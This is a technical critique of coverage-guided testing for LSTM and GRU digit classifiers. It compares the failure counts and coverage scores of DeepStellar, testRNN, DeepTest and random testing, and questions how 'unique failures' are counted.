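Determining whether coverage helps to find faults requires a comparison with unguided testing. Du and colleagues did not include one in their 2018 speech experiment, but they did in 2019 for their two digit-classification networks. They started with 100 images that both networks classified correctly and altered them by changing contrast or brightness, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or adding noise.

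One version of the program kept altered images that raised BSCov at (3,10), and another kept those that raised BTCov. Random testing used no coverage guidance. DeepTest, a tool by Tian and colleagues, used neuron coverage on the unrolled network. Each method ran for six hours, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Network | Result | Seeds | State guidance | Transition guidance | Random | DeepTest |
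| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-LSTM | BSCov | 54.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| MNIST-LSTM | BTCov | 15.1% | 53.4% | 96.4% | 73.9% | 26.2% |
| MNIST-LSTM | Unique failures | n/a | 87,596 | 41,614 | 2,219 | 300 |
| MNIST-GRU | BSCov | 63.2% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 88.8% | 69.0% |
| MNIST-GRU | BTCov | 14.4% | 42.8% | 93.9% | 71.8% | 21.3% |
| MNIST-GRU | Unique failures | n/a | 69,777 | 35,228 | 19,738 | 244 |

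This is the strongest published evidence for using abstract-state coverage to guide testing. Testing guided by state coverage found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. Testing guided by transition coverage also found more failures than random testing on both networks.

The size of the advantage is hard to trust, though. Random testing found nine times as many failures on the GRU as on the LSTM, even though the two networks have almost the same test accuracy and the runs started from the same images. The guided runs show no such difference and, if anything, found more failures on the LSTM. Du and colleagues don't explain this or publish the spread across the five runs. I would put more weight on the 3.5-fold advantage than on the 39-fold one, and in their abstract they also claim only "three times more" than random testing.

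They also don't say how many images each method tried in six hours, so readers can't calculate the share that failed. DeepTest's count of 300 failures might be low because its images were poorly chosen or because the program was slow.

### One fault or a thousand near-copies

Du and colleagues call the failures "unique" but don't define the word. If it means only that no two images are identical, adding slightly different noise to one misread image of a 4 could produce thousands of unique failures with the same cause. Testing the LSTM with state guidance produced an average of 876 failures per original image, so many of them are probably close variants of each other.

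The size of the queue is further evidence of this. With state guidance, an altered image joins the queue only if it adds at least one new state. The seeds visited about 345 of MNIST-LSTM's 632 states and the final score corresponds to about 618, so at most about 273 images can have joined. With transition guidance, the number of covered transitions rose from about 936 to about 5,965, so up to about 5,000 images could have joined.

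| Guidance on MNIST-LSTM | Largest possible queue | Unique failures | Failures per queued image, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | about 370 | 87,596 | about 235 |
| Transition | about 5,130 | 41,614 | about 8 |

State-guided testing therefore altered the same few hundred images repeatedly for six hours. Many of these images had already been altered at least once, so they were probably closer to being misread than clean digits were. The paper doesn't specify whether random testing always restarted from the clean originals. If it did, part of the advantage of state guidance would come from accumulated alterations rather than coverage. A fair control would keep randomly selected altered images in a queue of the same size.

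A simple way to count faults more carefully would be to group failures by original image and wrong answer. With 100 originals and nine possible wrong digits for each, this would give at most 900 groups. Two failures in one group could still have different causes, and two groups could share a cause, but the count would no longer grow without limit as the program adds noise. Grouping might also change how the methods rank, because transition guidance had a much larger queue to draw on and could have found more groups even with half as many failures.

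In their 2021 results, Huang and colleagues reported both the number of adversarial samples and the number of different original inputs that led to at least one. They compared random changes with a targeted search, which starts with random changes and then selects the tests that come closest to meeting an uncovered condition. Both methods produced 10,000 tests per network, or 2,000 for molecules, from a comparable set of seeds.

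| Network's task | Random: failures | Random: originals affected | Targeted: failures | Targeted: originals affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 226 | 18 | 244 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 308 | 88 | 367 | 97 |
| Molecules | 812 | 190 | 834 | 194 |
| Video | 3,613 | 112 | 4,201 | 156 |

On digits, the targeted search found only 8% more failures, but they came from 78% more originals, so a raw count would have missed most of the benefit. However, the average alteration was about 27% larger on digits and 21% larger on video, which could explain some of the benefit. The film reviews give clearer evidence because the targeted search found more failures there with smaller alterations. These results support guiding the search with testRNN's measures. They aren't evidence for guidance by abstract states, but the same experiment would be easy to run with BSCov.

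### The same number of tests for each method

Huang and colleagues also compared their tool, testRNN, with DeepStellar on a digit network. Each method generated 100,000 tests from 100 training images, so a faster method had no advantage. In the 2021 results, DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial samples with state guidance and 1,661 with transition guidance, while testRNN found 1,778 with random changes and 1,830 with its targeted search.

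These results are very different from those of Du and colleagues. The best method found only 15% more failures than the worst, random changes did better than either kind of abstract-state guidance, and transition guidance did slightly better than state guidance. The difference between 1,778 and 1,830 is small enough to be due to chance, and the failures aren't independent because they all come from 100 originals.

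The two experiments differ in more than the number of tests. Huang and colleagues used a network with two LSTM layers, added noise to digits in their own tool, testRNN, and counted a wrong answer only if the altered image stayed within a fixed distance of the original. That limit excludes the heavily altered images that a long guided run may accumulate. It is also unclear whether the random changes in testRNN and the guided changes in DeepStellar drew on the same alterations, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. Huang and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because testRNN competes with DeepStellar. Still, their experiment is the closest to an independent replication of the 2019 result, and it didn't reproduce the large advantage.

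If the aim is only to collect adversarial inputs, there may be a better choice than either tool. In the 2021 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues used gradients to search directly for harmful changes and succeeded on 348 of 500 digits. They cite testRNN's own results of 26 failures in 2,000 tests with random changes and 63 with targeted ones. The gap is large, although the networks were different and testRNN didn't run one test per image.

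### Comparing scores with failures

The six-hour runs suggest that comparing the coverage of two finished suites is a poor way to tell which method found more failures. On MNIST-LSTM, random testing reached a BTCov of 73.9% and found 2,219 failures, while state guidance reached 53.4% and found 87,596. Random testing also scored higher on WTCov and on both versions of boundary coverage, and the same was true on the GRU.

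BSCov did better, since it ranked random testing and DeepTest in the right order below the guided methods. But state and transition guidance both scored 97.78% on the LSTM, although one found twice as many failures as the other. On the GRU, transition guidance had a slightly higher BSCov than state guidance but found half as many failures. Four methods are also too few to say much about a correlation between coverage and failures found.

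A more basic problem with reading the table this way is that the coverage scores and failure counts may describe different sets of images, because failed tests never join the queue, as in the speech program. State guidance produced 87,596 failures with a BTCov of 53.4%, whereas adding 10,000 adversarial images to the originals in the other experiment gave 60.3% on the same network and grid. If the 53.4% included the failures, it would be oddly low unless nearly all of them were copies of each other.

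Failures can also keep accumulating after coverage levels off, since the program can go on altering the same queue. Du and colleagues stopped after six hours because coverage had more or less levelled off by then. A 12-hour run might have found nearly twice as many failures at almost the same coverage.

Guo and colleagues examined the relation more directly in 2021, for their own state measures and neuron coverage, on a language model, a spelling corrector and DeepSpeech. The correlations between coverage and the effect on the network's performance were weakly positive or even negative, though they don't publish the coefficients. They also found that coverage depended strongly on the number of inputs, and that different methods differed by less than 5% when they used equal numbers. So a higher score may often reflect little more than a larger test suite.

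There is little independent evidence on BSCov and BTCov. The statistical tests in *DeepCover* include both measures but don't relate a suite's score to its number of errors. *Marble*, by Du and colleagues, reuses the idea of an abstract model, but it comes from the group that introduced the two measures and studies robustness instead. Some newer methods for choosing tests look for signs of uncertainty in the state vectors without building a finite model.

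A simple experiment could settle whether higher coverage finds more faults in one network. Someone could draw 1,000 suites of 200 images each from a large pool of altered images, measure each suite's BSCov and BTCov, group its failures by original image and wrong answer, and count the groups. Since the suites would all be the same size, a positive correlation between coverage and the number of groups would be good evidence that suites with higher coverage find more faults. It would also help to match the suites on how strong the alterations are, because strongly altered images probably reach more states and cause more errors.

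### Should coverage track adversarial samples at all?

Huang and colleagues would object to using adversarial samples as the standard. They argue that coverage doesn't need to be strongly related to one kind of defect. They want tests to be diverse, so that they can expose many kinds of defect, and natural, so that the defects could occur in real use. A developer might learn more from ten failures on ordinary handwriting than from a thousand on bizarre images.

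I find this partly persuasive. Adversarial samples are only one way a network can go wrong, and an attack can find them efficiently without any coverage measure. But if coverage doesn't have to track known faults, its supporters have to show that it tracks diversity, using a measure other than coverage. One of the three indicators that Huang and colleagues propose is a higher score on more coverage measures, which is circular here.

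Their other two indicators are more useful. One is the number of different classes in the suite. In 2021, they generated 5,000 digit tests from 100 seeds, first with seeds of a single digit and then with seeds of all ten. testRNN's boundary coverage rose from 10% to 95%, while neuron coverage rose only from 93% to 100%. This check is sensible because a suite with only one digit is plainly worse for most purposes. Du and colleagues report no similar check for BSCov.

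The remaining indicator looks at the directions in which tests differ from their original image $x_0$:

$$\text{Diversity}(T) = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} \frac{(x_i - x_0)\cdot(x_j - x_0)}{\lVert x_i - x_0\rVert\,\lVert x_j - x_0\rVert}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the altered images. Each term of the sum is 1 if two alterations point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two identical alterations give a diversity of −1, two at right angles give −0.5, and two opposite ones give 0. Huang and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1, but the sum cannot be negative, so the highest possible diversity is 0.

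In a 2021 comparison using two seed images, testRNN produced the most diverse adversarial samples, with diversity scores of −0.28 and −0.29. DeepStellar scored −0.47 and −0.44, and a gradient attack scored −0.60 and −0.56. testRNN's samples were also the closest to the originals. This fits the aim of diverse and natural tests, but two seed images are very few. The choice of alteration may also affect the score more than the coverage measure does. Independent random noise on 784 pixels changes an image in a nearly unrelated direction each time, so it scores well on the diversity formula even if every noisy image fails for the same reason. Rotations of one digit change many of the same pixels and score worse.

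In an earlier paper on the tool, *testRNN* (2019), the test generator deliberately avoided using the coverage measures as targets, to prevent what the paper calls "gaming against criteria". The later targeted search aims directly at uncovered conditions. That may be a good way to find tests, but it makes a score of 100% much weaker evidence that the suite is thorough, because the program selected the tests to get that score. The same applies to DeepStellar's BSCov after a run guided by BSCov.

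### Are state and transition coverage the weaker measures?

Huang and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that DeepStellar's basic state coverage is weaker than their boundary coverage, and that its basic transition coverage is weaker than their step-wise coverage. They call measure A weaker than measure B if no suite can score lower on A than on B. If the claim were true, a suite with full boundary coverage would also have full basic state coverage, and there would be little reason to build a grid.

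Their measures first reduce the network's vectors at each step to a single number. Boundary coverage, which isn't the same as DeepStellar's $n$-SBCov, uses the average value of the forget gate, the part of an LSTM that controls how much memory it keeps. A test meets the condition for a step if this average is at least 80% of the way from its lowest to its highest value in training. Step-wise coverage uses

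$$\Delta_t = |p_t - p_{t-1}| + |q_t - q_{t-1}|$$

where $p_t$ is the sum of the positive numbers in the output vector $h_t$ and $q_t$ is the sum of the negative ones. Its condition requires $\Delta_t$ to be at least 60% of the way up its range. For digits, Huang and colleagues use rows 4 to 24, which gives 21 conditions for each measure.

A sum discards most of the information that a grid uses. The vectors (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) have the same sum but could easily lie in different cells. A test can therefore meet a condition in many ways, and we can infer little about which cells the suite has visited from the condition being met once.

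If each of the 21 boundary conditions can be met, 21 tests are enough for full boundary coverage, one for each condition. At 28 steps per image, those tests visit at most 588 states. DeepStellar's MNIST-LSTM model at (3,10) has 632 seen states, so BSCov on a model of that size could be at most 93%, even in the unlikely case that no two steps shared a cell. Similarly, 21 tests could give full step-wise coverage but make at most 588 of 6,186 seen transitions, for a BTCov below 10%.

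Huang and colleagues limit their claim to "ideal parameter settings" but don't say what those settings are. They warn that the ordering may fail with the thresholds they used. A very coarse grid would make BSCov weaker than almost any other measure, and a very fine one would make it extremely hard to satisfy. The ordering therefore depends on both sets of parameters and doesn't hold for the measures in general.

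Their own 2021 results also go against it. The table combines their scores for the 100 seeds with their cross-comparison of the two tools.

| Suite | BSCov | BTCov | testRNN boundary | testRNN step-wise | testRNN temporal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds | 45% | 11% | 14% | 38% | 24% |
| DeepStellar, state guidance | 80% | 32% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| DeepStellar, transition guidance | 82% | 63% | 10% | 24% | 20% |
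| testRNN, random | 78% | 63% | 57% | 67% | 70% |
| testRNN, targeted | 78% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Temporal coverage, their third measure, divides the sequence into five segments and checks which patterns of low, middle and high values the network's summed output follows. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns.

The targeted suite has full boundary and step-wise coverage but a BSCov of 78% and a BTCov of 64%, which their definition of "weaker" doesn't allow. In the two testRNN rows, the targeted search raised boundary coverage from 57% to 100% without changing BSCov, and raised step-wise coverage from 67% to 100% with a gain of one point in BTCov. On this network, covering more of testRNN's conditions barely increased coverage of abstract states.

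Huang and colleagues emphasise the other half of the table, where DeepStellar's suites do badly on testRNN's measures. They conclude that testRNN's tests can satisfy DeepStellar's measures but not the reverse. However, both DeepStellar suites score lower on all three testRNN measures than the 100 seeds do, and a suite that still contained all its seeds would score at least as high as they do. The scores are probably lower because Huang and colleagues reduced each suite to a minimal one, in which removing any test would lower the score on the suite's target measure, and this removed many of the seeds.

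It isn't clear that the testRNN suites went through the same reduction. The random suite had no target measure to reduce it by, and its scores on testRNN's measures match those of the full 100,000 tests. A minimal suite for the targeted search would need at most 285 tests, one for each condition, yet the targeted suite's BTCov is slightly higher than that of the whole random suite. The seeds, which are a third as many, reached only 11%. If the table compares nearly complete testRNN suites with heavily reduced DeepStellar ones, DeepStellar's low scores are weak evidence of what its tests originally covered. Scoring all four complete suites on all the measures would be fairer.
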